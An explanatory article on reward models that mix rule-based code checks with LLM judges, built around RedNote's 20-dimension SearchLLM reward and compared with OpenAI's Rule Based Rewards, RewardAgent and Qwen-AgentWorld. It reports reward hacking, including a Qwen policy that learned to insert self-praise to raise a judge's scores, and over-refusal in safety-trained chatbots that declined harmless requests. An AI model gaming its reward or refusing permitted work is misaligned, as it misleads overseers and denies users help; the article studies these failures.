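# Multi-dimensional reward models that combine rule-based checks with LLM judges

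## What a reward model is, and what it means for its scores to be interpretable

A reward model is a program or model that scores a language model's answers so that training can make the higher-scoring kind of answer more common. The language model being trained is called the policy. Most reward models return one number per answer. A multi-dimensional reward model returns several, one for each named quality, such as factual grounding or length. Some designs produce these scores with a mix of short pieces of code and a second language model that acts as a judge. Designers often call the scores interpretable, a word that can mean at least three different things.

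A user of RedNote, a Chinese social platform with an AI search feature, asked why the leaves of a Peach Egg succulent had grown tumour-like bumps. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes a translation of one model's answer. The answer identified the disease as anthracnose, cited a retrieved document and gave sensible-sounding advice on isolation, watering and ventilation. But it also attributed anthracnose to bacteria and recommended an antibiotic. Anthracnose is a fungal disease, so the antibiotic would not help the plant. Suppose the answer had also broken the platform's layout rules, with stray formatting symbols all over the screen.

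If a reward model gives that answer 0.3 out of 1, an engineer who finds the score in a log cannot tell why it is low. A true but unreadable answer might also get 0.3. Three separate scores (0 for factual grounding, 0.9 for clarity, 0 for format) have the same average, but they show that the faults are in grounding and format. Such a list is called a score vector, and each quality in it is a dimension.

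### Fitting a single score to preferences

Training runs in a loop, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes in detail. The policy writes answers to prompts from a training set, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Training usually also penalises the policy for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the original. The policy receives only the score in this loop, without any correction or explanation.

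The classic reward model learns that number from comparisons. An annotator reads two answers to one prompt and picks the better, since comparing two answers is often easier and more reliable than putting a mark on one, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. Developers then take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs a single number, and fit it so that the chosen answers score above the rejected ones. The usual statistical model for this is the Bradley-Terry model:

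$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y_c the answer the annotator chose, y_r the other answer, and r the reward. The probability is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, 0.73 when y_c's reward is higher by 1, and 0.88 when it is higher by 2. Fitting minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs, which amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. A pair's loss is 0.31 if y_c's reward is higher by 1 and 1.31 if it is lower by 1.

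The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change its result, as Lambert points out. A reward of 3.2 therefore means little by itself.

The label on each pair also records only which answer the annotator preferred, not why. If the bacterial answer is paired with one that correctly blames a fungus but rambles, an annotator who knows plants will probably pick the rambling one, while an annotator who doesn't may well prefer the tidy bacterial answer. The fitted reward therefore reflects whatever the annotators happened to respond to, as *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests. Wolfe's overview, *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, adds that developers lose fine control over the criteria this way, and that the model can overfit to accidental features such as length or formatting. Annotators could give a separate preference for each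 criterion, but that multiplies the data to collect and requires the developer to maintain one reward model per criterion.

### From a group of rewards to a training signal

How a reward changes the policy depends on the training method. A common choice for rewards built from explicit criteria is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, trains a second large network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*), and the average reward of the group becomes the baseline. The advantage of answer i in a group of G answers is

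$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If the advantage is zero, the answer's probability doesn't change.

The scores below, for four answers to the succulent question, are invented. Each answer's reward is the unweighted average of its scores on the three dimensions. Answer D is the one from the opening example.

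| Answer | Grounding | Clarity | Format | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: true, good layout | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.9 | +1.41 |
| B: true, broken layout | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C: false, good layout | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| D: false, broken layout | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | −1.41 |

The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.21. (Conventions for the standard deviation differ, as *OR Else* (2026) mentions; dividing by three instead of four inside it would give advantages of ±1.22.)

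Answer C tells the user to treat a fungus with antibiotics, but training does nothing to discourage it because its good layout offsets its false claim in the average. The score vector distinguished C from the true answer, B, but averaging the scores removed that difference.

An answer's advantage also depends on the other answers in its group. If the other three answers had all scored 0.3, answer C would have an advantage of +1.73 and training would promote it. So to explain what training did with an answer, a log has to include the scores of the whole group, not only that answer's score vector.

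The advantages also don't preserve the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 produce exactly the same four advantages as those in the table, even though these rewards barely differ. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that skips this division, but it gives less weight to hard prompts on which only one or two answers succeed, and those may be the most instructive. When all the rewards in a group are equal, the standard deviation is zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid an error, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

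When the reward covers a whole answer, *DeepSeekMath* gives every token the same advantage, which also limits how precisely the model can learn from the score. Training on answer D makes the sound advice to isolate the plant less probable, along with the word "bacteria".

### What code can settle and what needs a judge

A rule-based check scores a response with a deterministic test in code, such as a pattern that valid formatting must match or an upper limit on length. Such checks can cover the criteria that Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, call "mechanical", meaning that a program can compute whether they are true from the text of the response. Word and paragraph counts, forbidden terms, format validity and arithmetic all qualify. Where a reference answer exists, code can also test for an exact match, which is standard practice in mathematics. Verma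 (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes this as training against a program, in contrast to training against a learned judge. Anybody can rerun a rule-based check on the same text and get the same verdict.

Checking whether a document supports a claim is different, because it requires reading the two together. Wu and colleagues print a corrected answer beside the bacterial one, and both cite document 2. Code that checks for the citation marker passes both answers. A search for the word "fungal" would catch this particular error, but it would also pass the sentence "this is not a fungal disease".

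An LLM judge is a language model that scores an answer against a stated criterion, either from a prompt or after special training. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), for example, the judge receives the user's prompt, the response and one criterion, and must reply with a single word, PRESENT or NOT_PRESENT. A second version of the judge's prompt covers pitfalls, which are mistakes that a good answer avoids, and for these PRESENT counts as 0.

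Other judges compare two answers side by side or mark one answer on a scale. Liu and Wang prefer to score each answer alone because GRPO requires a value for each answer, which a side-by-side comparison doesn't provide. To assess grounding, the judge also needs the documents that the search system retrieved for the query. RedNote's reward model therefore takes as input the query, the earlier turns of the session, the retrieved documents and the answer.

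Wolfe lists several known biases of LLM judges, including a tendency to favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, and answers the judge model wrote itself.

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with weights, against which a judge scores an answer. Lambert reprints a ten-item rubric for a request from a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Some items are tagged "hard rule", such as including exactly five artefacts, and others are tagged "principle", such as using engaging language.

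Some hard rules need a judge. The museum rubric also requires each artefact to come from a different culture and period, which matching text patterns can't check. Liu and Wang treat whether a criterion is a hard rule or a principle as separate from how to check it. Their judge decides for each criterion whether to write and run a Python program, and it runs one in 58.9% of the judging records in their training data.

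Some direct evidence supports dividing the work between code and an LLM. *VerIF* (2025) compared three ways of verifying whether answers follow instructions: code alone, an LLM alone, and a combination in which code checks length, format and keywords while an LLM checks style and content. The combination did much better than either method alone, and each method was more accurate than the other on the constraints it was assigned.

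### Readable, traceable, valid

Wu and colleagues call single-number reward models opaque and describe their own output as an interpretable score vector. "Interpretable" can mean three things. A score vector is readable if a person can see from it which criterion failed, traceable if they can follow the training reward back to the criteria, and valid if each score measures the quality it names. The opening example of 0, 0.9 and 0 has all three properties, at least if the judges scored correctly, but many reward models have only one or two.

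A reward model's score can be readable without being traceable. Wolfe describes two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. Under explicit aggregation, a judge scores each criterion separately and a formula adds up the weighted scores. Under implicit aggregation, the judge receives all the criteria with their weights and returns one overall score. If that judge also comments on each criterion, an engineer can read the comments and learn, for example, that the layout is broken. But no formula connects the comments to the overall score, and the judge may have written fair comments and then scored mainly on length.

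In research on automated essay scoring, *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) asks researchers to test how well an explanation reproduces the model's scores before interpreting it. Otherwise, an appealing explanation can be mistaken for an accurate one. Even an explicit aggregation formula only traces the overall score back to the judge's score for each criterion. It doesn't explain how the judge, another language model, arrived at a 0 for grounding.

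A vector can also be readable and traceable but wrong. Suppose the grounding judge tends to pass any claim with a citation. The bacterial answer now scores 1 for grounding, 0.9 for clarity and 0 for format, for an average of 0.63. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and format is clearly the lowest score, so an engineer who trusts the vector will repair the layout and leave the antibiotic in. Training on that score would also encourage citations whether or not they support the claims. This could lead to reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without an improvement in quality.

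*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) uses educational testing theory to explain what is missing in such a case. Samuel Messick argued that validity is how well evidence and theory support the interpretation people draw from a test's scores, not a property of the test. On this view, the label "grounding" at the top of a column is a hypothesis about what the column measures. A score also provides no evidence about anything outside the checks. If no dimension covers the dose of fungicide, a response can score perfectly on every dimension and still give the wrong dose.

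One way to gather the evidence is to compare a judge's verdicts with people's on each criterion. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tests 18 models as judges against 2,458 human-labeled yes-or-no verdicts. Such tests become more necessary as the number of criteria grows. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes strong dependence on the verifier's quality as an inherent drawback of using rubrics.

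Scores can also be valid without being readable. A single-number reward model might track experts' overall preferences closely and still not show what is wrong with a particular answer. The reverse, scores that are readable but not valid, is perhaps more worrying, and Liu and Wang observed a version of it. They trained a model to write rubrics, and rewarded it whenever a judge using its rubric scored the preferred answer in a pair above the other. With training, the reward model ranked answers more accurately, but its rubrics moved further from the ones experts had written and so became a poorer account of what experts look for.

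## A published design: how answers are scored in RedNote's AI search

The answer that gave bacteria as the cause of anthracnose came from Wu and colleagues' starting model. They trained this model with GRPO against a reward with 20 dimensions and named the result SearchLLM, which RedNote deployed in its AI search. They also published a short definition of each dimension. We can use these definitions to work out what a judge would have to read to give each score, and where a score could mislead an engineer who relies on it.

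SearchLLM receives candidate documents that an ordinary retrieval system has gathered from users' notes, the web and real-time tools. It first writes an intent plan, which splits the user's need into facets and specifies how evidence should support each one. For the succulent question, the facets might be the cause of the bumps, the treatment and the protection of nearby plants. The model then selects a small set of documents that covers the facets without repetition and writes the answer from them.

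### What the reward model reads

Wu and colleagues write the context as x = (q, h, E), where q is the query, h is the session history and E is the retrieved evidence. The reward model scores the output y, which includes both the intent plan and the answer.

Scoring the plan can help locate a fault. One RedNote user asked which gate to use for Baixi, a scenic area on Changbai Mountain, when coming from Wanda Resort. The starting model gave directions to the West Slope instead. If its plan had already replaced Baixi with the West Slope, a low planning score would reveal that the error began there. If the plan named Baixi correctly, the model went wrong later, while choosing documents or writing the answer.

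The history matters most for follow-up questions. After the anthracnose answer, the user might ask "How often should I water it?", and a judge without h would have no way to identify "it". Such questions may now be more common on RedNote. The company has merged its AI search with its chat assistant, Diandian, so that every search becomes a chat record, according to a column on the Chinese technology site DoNews (奇点湃, 2026, *小红书做AI，打的是一场防守战*).

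A judge can't catch some mistakes from the three inputs alone. In January 2026, a user asked when they could listen to the song "Skibidi" for free. The starting model recommended its radio premiere on 27 August 2025. The answer cited documents and gave the right date, but the premiere was months in the past. To catch this, a judge needs the current date, which isn't part of q, h or E as Wu and colleagues define them. RedNote may add the date to the judge's prompt, but the published description doesn't mention it.

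### Nine bottom-line constraints

Wu and colleagues divide the 20 dimensions into two layers. The first contains nine "bottom-line" constraints, which are binary or nearly so. An answer that fails any one of them is supposed to be unusable. Every score lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better, even for the several dimensions named after faults. For example, a score of 1 for Claim Hallucination means that the judge found no made-up claims.

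Wu and colleagues don't list the inputs of each judge separately, so the last column below is an inference from their definitions.

| Dimension | A score of 1 means | Needed besides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight Hallucination | The first sentence has no obvious hallucination | E |
| Claim Hallucination | The individual claims contain no hallucination | E |
| LLM Knowledge | The facts hold up against an outside source | Something beyond q, h and E |
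| No Supply Reject | The model declined to answer if it had no evidence | q and E |
| Self Consistency | The answer doesn't contradict itself | Nothing |
| Answer Quality | The answer isn't gibberish or extremely poor | Nothing |
| Multi-round Repeat Conflict | The answer doesn't contradict or heavily repeat earlier turns | h |
| Format | The layout is well formed | Nothing |
| Response Length | The length is within an acceptable range | Nothing |

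Claim Hallucination and LLM Knowledge both concern truth, but the first compares the answer with the evidence E and the second compares it with outside knowledge. Much of RedNote's evidence consists of notes by ordinary users, and one of them may well have written that anthracnose is bacterial. An answer that repeats such a note agrees with E but is false, so a judge that reads only E would pass it. A check against outside knowledge could catch the error. Wu and colleagues mention external knowledge bases for this purpose but don't name them.

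The paper describes the refusal dimension in two ways. In the list of definitions, the model refuses when no evidence is available, but in the main text it refuses when the evidence is insufficient. The difference affects whether code can score this dimension or a judge is needed. Code can detect that E is empty, but if the search returned five documents about other succulents, a person or a model has to read them to decide whether they answer a question about Peach Egg.

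A score of 1 for refusal can also be ambiguous. If the search found ample evidence, the model had no reason to refuse, and the 1 may mean only that the criterion didn't apply. The same is true of the score for contradicting earlier turns when the query is the first in its session. An engineer who averages these scores over a week of traffic could therefore see a very high figure that mostly reflects easy cases. Wu and colleagues don't explain how they score an answer when a criterion doesn't apply.

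### Eleven behavioural objectives

The second layer covers how well the model handles vague queries and poor evidence, and how well the answer suits the reader. These scores are meant to guide training once an answer has met the constraints.

| Dimension | A high score means | Needed besides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Query Satisfaction | The answer addresses the question that the user asked | q, and h for follow-ups |
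| Planning Quality | The plan reasons well under uncertainty | q, h and the plan |
| Reference Beneficiality | The evidence really helps to answer the question | q and E |
| Reference Conflict | The documents don't strongly conflict | E |
| Reference Irrelevant | No document is completely irrelevant | q and E |
| Reference Satisfaction | The evidence covers the user's main and secondary needs | q and E |
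| Reference Diversity | The evidence is varied | E |
| Claim Diversity | The answer makes a rich variety of relevant claims | q |
| Answer Useful | Little of the answer is off topic | q |
| Answer Firstness | The core of the answer comes early | q |
| Redundant Repetition | The answer doesn't ramble or repeat itself badly | Nothing |

On this reading, 14 of the 20 dimensions require some part of the context, so a reward model given only the answer could not score them properly. The evidence is the most important, since eight dimensions depend on it. Only one dimension requires the session history by definition, although the history also helps to interpret the query.

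The five "reference" dimensions appear to grade documents more than prose. RedNote samples 16 answers per query for GRPO, and a score that depends only on a fixed E would be the same for all 16, so it couldn't favour one over another. The scores can differ if the judges grade the documents selected for each answer. SearchLLM chooses its own documents from the candidate pool, and Wu and colleagues refer in the main text to the usefulness of the content that the model used. But the formal definitions don't settle whether the judges score each answer's own selection, because they place E in the context and list only the plan and the answer as output.

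The reference scores are useful for diagnosis either way. If Reference Irrelevant is low, an engineer should check retrieval and document selection before the writing.

Some of the names are less helpful. "Answer Useful" covers only off-topic content and conciseness, so a score of 0.9 does not show that the answer helped the user, though an engineer might read it that way. The bacterial answer could score well because it stays on topic, but the answer about Baixi could not, because it added taxi fares, advice on motion sickness and a suggestion to bring a windbreaker. Similarly, Query Satisfaction tests whether the model answered the right question, so a wrong answer to that question can pass.

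### Two rules and eighteen judges

Wu and colleagues describe their system as combining rule-based checks with LLM judges, but they mark only Format and Response Length as rule-based. The other 18 dimensions rely on a judge.

The paper's main text gives "n-gram statistics" as an example of a rule. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and code can detect repetition with little compute by counting how often the same runs recur. Yet in the list of dimensions, an LLM is listed as the judge of repetition both within an answer and across turns. Code may supply counts that the LLM then interprets, or the statistics may belong to the format check, but the published description is unclear on this point.

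The judge is DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The policy started from a different model family, Alibaba's Qwen3, which should reduce the known bias of LLM judges toward their own outputs. This difference doesn't address other biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

Using the same model for 18 scores makes them harder to interpret. If DeepSeek-R1 were wrong about anthracnose, it could pass the bacterial answer on both Claim Hallucination and LLM Knowledge. An engineer might take the two passing scores as independent confirmation, even though both came from the same error.

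The judges also need a lot of computing power. RedNote ran its experiments on 18 nodes (servers with several GPUs each) and used 16 of them for the reward system. If each judged dimension takes a separate call, scoring the 16 answers to one query takes 288 calls, and a single pass over the 500,000 search contexts in the training set would take 144 million. RedNote may save calls by asking for several scores at once, but then a judge's score for one quality could influence its scores for the others.

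### Safety and weights

Wu and colleagues list safety among their non-negotiable requirements, and their annotators score it, but none of the 20 dimensions measures it. The refusal dimension covers missing evidence, not dangerous requests. If a user asked how to misuse a pesticide and the retrieved documents explained it, an accurate, tidy summary of those documents could score 1 on all nine constraints.

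The vector may lack a safety score because RedNote blocks dangerous answers with a separate filter, although Wu and colleagues don't describe one. They may also regard safety as partly a question of truth, since they present the antibiotic recommendation as a failure of both. The hallucination scores would then cover only the safety problems that arise from false statements. In either case, an engineer can't tell from the vector whether an answer is safe.

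The training reward is a weighted average of the behavioural scores, multiplied by a factor computed from the constraints. Experts set the behavioural weights, but Wu and colleagues don't publish those either. Without them, an outsider who had the full vector still could not trace a reward back to its scores the way RedNote's engineers can. The constraints have no individual weights, so a 0 for layout lowers the reward as much as a 0 for false claims.

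This equal treatment is a debatable judgment about what matters, because recommending the wrong medicine can kill a user's plant, while a stray formatting symbol is only a nuisance.

### How experts calibrate the judges

To align the judges with human experts, RedNote assembled 40,000 labelled examples from random search logs and past failures. Experts gave single answers a yes-or-no label on the more objective criteria and chose the better of two answers on the more subjective ones. Wu and colleagues don't explain how RedNote uses these labels to adjust the judges. It might rewrite their prompts, train DeepSeek-R1 further, or do both.

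The two kinds of label give the scores different meanings. A score of 1 for Self Consistency corresponds to a verdict an expert could have given. For Answer Firstness, a label only ranks one answer in a pair above the other, so a score of 0.9 has no fixed meaning by itself, like the reward of a model fitted to preferences. The weighted average still treats that score as an amount that can offset a low score on another dimension.

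In the annotation tool, experts first score each answer on the constraints and then compare answers side by side. RedNote divides the experts into two groups. The blind group sees the query and the answer, as a user would. The assisted group also sees the reward system's written reasoning and its citations of the evidence. The tool can also display the retrieved notes and the policy's intent analysis, which RedNote presumably hides from the blind group.

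The blind group is meant to guard against anchoring, the tendency to stick to a suggestion already seen. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect in a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowdworkers, who assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations. Some saw labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions didn't make people faster but made them more confident, and people adopted so many that the distribution of labels changed significantly. When the researchers graded language models against these labels, the models appeared to perform better.

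If RedNote used only assisted annotators, it would run the same risk that its judges might agree with the experts because the experts had followed the judges. The size of the effect could differ, though, because assigning themes to a conversation is subjective and has several plausible answers, while anthracnose has a definite cause that an expert can look up.

Assisted annotators have their own advantage because they can look for errors that sound plausible, but it is uncertain how many they find. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into a model's reasoning about moral scenarios, then showed 800 people one example each and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. People flagged 69% of the examples with contradictions and 66% of those with invented details, but only 39% of those with omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the examples without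 errors. A confident tone made people less likely to report an error, and those who agreed with the model's conclusion tended to report fewer.

These were crowdworkers reading about moral questions, so the percentages may not apply to trained annotators who check search answers. But a judge can easily leave out a relevant fact. In its reasoning, it might note that the bacterial answer cites document 2 but omit the cause given in that document. Everything in the reasoning would be true, so an annotator would have to open the document to see the problem.

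When the two groups disagree, senior experts decide the case and clarify the scoring standard. Suppose the blind group passes the bacterial answer and the assisted group fails it. The assisted annotators may have read in document 2 that anthracnose is fungal, or they may simply have repeated the judge's verdict. They received the reasoning and the evidence together, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which happened. A third group given the documents but not the reasoning would help separate the two explanations. If both groups pass the answer, the senior experts have no disagreement to resolve, and the error stays in the labels.

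RedNote also tests each new version of the evaluator before adopting it. The new version must do no worse than the old one on a frozen regression benchmark, a set of test cases that doesn't change between versions. It must then complete a stable "shadow run" in the production environment. In software engineering, a shadow run usually means that the new version processes live traffic but only the old version's outputs are used.

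A frozen benchmark helps keep the meaning of a score stable, so engineers can compare this month's grounding scores with last month's. But it may conflict with the senior experts' work. If they become stricter about weak citations, some of the benchmark's labels will be outdated, and a judge that follows the new standard will appear to have got worse. RedNote would then have to relabel the benchmark and lose some comparability with earlier versions. Wu and colleagues don't discuss this case, and they don't give the benchmark's size or the margin that counts as a decline.

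### The plant answer with all twenty scores

The scores below are invented. They show how the bacterial answer might look in RedNote's log if its layout were fine and the judges found only one fault.

| Group | Scores |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | Highlight Hallucination 1, **Claim Hallucination 0**, LLM Knowledge 1, No Supply Reject 1 |
| Basic quality | Self Consistency 1, Answer Quality 1, Multi-round Repeat Conflict 1 |
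| Format | Format 1, Response Length 1 |
| Query | Query Satisfaction 0.9, Planning Quality 0.9 |
| Evidence | All five reference dimensions 0.9 |
| Richness | Claim Diversity 0.9 |
| Usability | Answer Useful 0.9, Answer Firstness 0.9, Redundant Repetition 0.9 |

The plain average of these scores is 0.90, which looks good. RedNote's formula would give a lower score because the 0 reduces the whole reward, but the score would be just as low if every claim were true and the layout were broken instead.

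The vector lets the engineer narrow down the problem quickly. The format scores rule out the layout, and the reference scores suggest that the model had useful documents, so the problem probably lies in how the model used them. The first sentence passed, so the false claim probably comes later. Indeed, the first sentence names anthracnose, and the second wrongly attributes it to bacteria. But the vector doesn't identify which sentence is false, and a single 0 may stand for one false claim or several. To find out, the engineer has to read the judge's reasoning or the answer.

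The vector also contains an error. LLM Knowledge is 1, but it should be 0 because the claim about bacteria conflicts with standard references. Texas A&M's *Cacti and Succulents*, a plant disease handbook, attributes anthracnose in cacti to the fungus *Colletotrichum*, and Krasnow (2024), in *Greenhouse Pest Message, October 29, 2024*, gives the same pathogen for succulents in general. A 0 for claims with a 1 for knowledge could mean that the model added a true fact that its documents didn't contain. An engineer who looks up anthracnose will find that the claim is false, so the knowledge judge needs attention as well as the policy.

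If the two scores were reversed, with 1 for claims and 0 for knowledge, the false statement would probably have come from a document. The engineer would then want to improve the sources, because training the policy to follow its evidence more closely would make it repeat the error more reliably.

Even the 1 for the first sentence is uncertain, because the diagnosis of anthracnose may be wrong. The user described tumour-like bumps, but Texas A&M describes anthracnose in cacti as a moist, light brown rot with pink pustules, which doesn't sound like the same thing. The diagnosis could still be right, because Peach Egg isn't a cactus and Krasnow warns that leaf spots on succulents often look atypical. Highlight Hallucination tests only for obvious errors, which don't include a doubtful diagnosis. The corrected answer that Wu and colleagues print beside the bacterial one opens with the same diagnosis,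 so comparing the two wouldn't reveal the problem either.

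## Other designs that join rules and LLM judges

RedNote scores two dimensions with code and 18 with an LLM judge. Other teams split the dimensions differently and use other formulas to combine the scores. The formula matters most when the code and the judge disagree, for instance when an answer passes every code check but the judge considers it false. It also determines whether an engineer can tell from the final reward what the code checks contributed.

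### Yes-or-no statements with fitted weights

OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards use a language model to grade every "rule" and, despite the name, contain no rule-based checks. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests politely without refusing harmless ones. They broke this policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "it contains a short apology" or "it criticises the user's morals". A grader model answers yes or no for each proposition, and the reward uses the probability of "yes", so a doubtful case might count as 0.6.

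The request determines which propositions are desirable. If a user asks for malware, the ideal response apologises briefly and refuses. If a user asks the chatbot to classify a hateful sentence, refusing is itself the fault. Mu and colleagues use 20 features for firm refusals, 23 for gentler refusals (in conversations about self-harm) and 18 for requests that the chatbot should fulfil. Five features in each set are probabilities of broader classes, such as "ideal" or "disallowed", which they calculate by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions. The total reward for response c to prompt p is

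$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model fitted to preferences about helpfulness, the φ_i are the features, and the w_i are their weights.

A model writes four responses of differing quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. The policy document already implies how these responses should rank, and the weights are fitted to that ranking. For each pair, the loss is max(0, 1 + R_tot(worse) − R_tot(better)), which is zero once the better response scores at least 1 point higher. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are so few weights.

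The method needs little human labelling. The researchers labelled 518 completions by hand and used them to improve the grader's prompts. On this set, the smallest grader was 43.8% accurate, worse than a coin toss, and the largest was 93.6% accurate, so the design depends heavily on a capable grader.

Mu and colleagues compared three chatbots, and members of their team rated the responses without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

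| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The chatbot trained on human labels was the safest, but it refused about 15% of harmless requests. The gap between 97.1 and 95.8 is small, given standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. A larger test with 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations shows a clearer difference between those two chatbots. Llama Guard 2, an outside safety classifier, rated 86% of responses safe after helpfulness training alone, 95% with Rule Based Rewards and 99% with human labels.

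An engineer can split the total reward into the preference score and the weighted features. But a proposition can count twice, once through its own weight and again through the classes, so no single term shows its full effect. A high enough preference score can also make up for a broken rule. Fitting the weights makes this less likely, but only for the preference model used in the fitting.

The size of the weights matters too. In a test on smaller chatbots, Mu and colleagues set the class weights by hand to values between −1 and 1, and 2.9% of firm refusals had the ideal style. That share rose to 67.5% with weights ten times as large and to 76.7% with fitted weights.

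The forerunner of this design was Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that Glaese, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) presented in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They also divided good behaviour into rules but relied on people to spot violations. According to Mu and colleagues, the Sparrow team collected more than 14,000 annotated conversations and trained a second reward model to detect broken rules.

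Mu and colleagues skip that training step because a reward model can fail to learn an instruction from its examples. The first version of their own human-label baseline, for example, refused every harmless request in the evaluation because too few of its training examples marked such refusals as bad.

### Choosing the checks for each request

RewardAgent also adds checks to a preference score, but some of its checks do run as code. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, define the reward for answer y to request x as

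$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

where the a_i are scores from separate checks and A_x is the set of checks that apply to the request. A language model called the router chooses that set. It reads the request along with a short description of each check and when to use it. Peng and colleagues built two checks, one for factuality and one for explicit constraints such as a word limit. The succulent question would presumably need only the first, while "explain this in under 100 words" would need both.

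The factuality check compares two answers. A language model lists the claims on which they differ, such as whether the cause is bacteria or a fungus, and writes queries about them. It then gathers evidence from a search engine or its own memory and scores both answers. Checking only the differences saves searches, but it makes each answer's score depend on the other answer. If both answers wrongly named bacteria as the cause, the error would not appear on the list.

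To score constraints, a language model extracts each one from the request and writes a Python test for it. If the test crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again. The score is the share of tests that the answer passes. But the model may misunderstand a constraint and, for example, write a test that counts 100 characters instead of 100 words. That error then affects every answer the test scores.

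Peng and colleagues measured how often RewardAgent picked the better of two answers. With GPT-4o mini as the router and running the checks, it averaged 72.5% over three benchmarks, while ArmoRM, the preference model inside it, averaged 56.5% alone. To test whether the checking procedures mattered or whether adding a second model was enough, they replaced each check with a direct score from GPT-4o mini. Replacing the constraint check lowered accuracy on the constraint benchmark from 75.5% to 60.4%. Replacing the factuality check lowered accuracy on RM-Bench, which includes pairs with subtle factual errors, from 73.1% to 54.0%.

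The router makes mistakes. When the researchers always supplied the appropriate check, accuracy rose by two to four points on each benchmark. The same change raised accuracy from 52.9% to 73.1% on one benchmark when the much weaker Llama3-8B filled most roles.

If the log keeps each term, an engineer can see which parts of the reward came from the Python tests, the factuality check and ArmoRM. The log should also record the router's choices. RedNote's published description doesn't make clear how to score a criterion that doesn't apply, and RewardAgent avoids the problem by leaving the term out. But a missing factuality term isn't evidence that the answer is true.

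Peng and colleagues set every weight to 1, so failing a check completely lowers an answer's reward by one point. The answer can still outrank one that passes if its preference score is more than one point higher. The relative influence of the checks and the preference score therefore depends on how widely ArmoRM's scores vary.

### A fixed share for code

Another design puts the rule-based score and the LLM judge's score on the same scale and gives each a fixed weight. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that simulates computer environments. For example, it predicts what a real terminal would print in response to a command. Developers can train agents inside the simulation.

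An LLM judge compares each prediction with the real output and scores five dimensions from 1 to 5: format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The team multiplies the mean by 5, which gives a judged score J between 5 and 25. Some training examples also come with code that tests the prediction and returns 0 or 1, which the team scales to a score V of 0 or 25. The ratio of judge to code is 9:1. As a weighted average, the reward is

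$$R = 0.9\,J + 0.1\,V$$

Five times the mean of five scores is their sum, so each extra point from the judge adds 0.9 to the reward. Three extra points, on any dimensions, add 2.7, which is more than the 2.5 added by passing the code test. For example, a prediction with a judged score of 20 that fails the test gets a reward of 18, while one with a judged score of 17 that passes gets 17.8.

The arithmetic happens to let an engineer work out from the total whether the code's test passed. If the judge gives only whole marks, a reward of 18 must mean a judged score of 20 and a failed test, because no other combination produces it. But the total does not show the five separate scores.

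Those scores improved at different rates, even though the policy received only a single combined reward. Over 440 training steps of the smaller model, consistency rose by 0.29 points and quality by only 0.11. Factuality rose from 2.03 to 2.26 but remained the lowest score throughout.

The Qwen Team includes the code test partly to limit reward hacking. During training, the policy learned to insert self-praise into its predictions, such as a statement that an operation had succeeded and every field was correct. These phrases raised the judge's scores, but they can't raise the score from code that tests the output itself. However, the test makes up only a tenth of the reward, so it can't offset much self-praise. If self-praise gains three points from the judge, it still increases the total reward, even if it makes the prediction fail the test. The team also told the judge to require exact matches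 for predictable content, and hid the policy's reasoning from the judge.

On the team's own benchmark, which uses the same five dimensions, training raised the smaller model's score from 47.7 to 56.4 out of 100. This gain came from three training stages, so it doesn't show how much the reward formula contributed.

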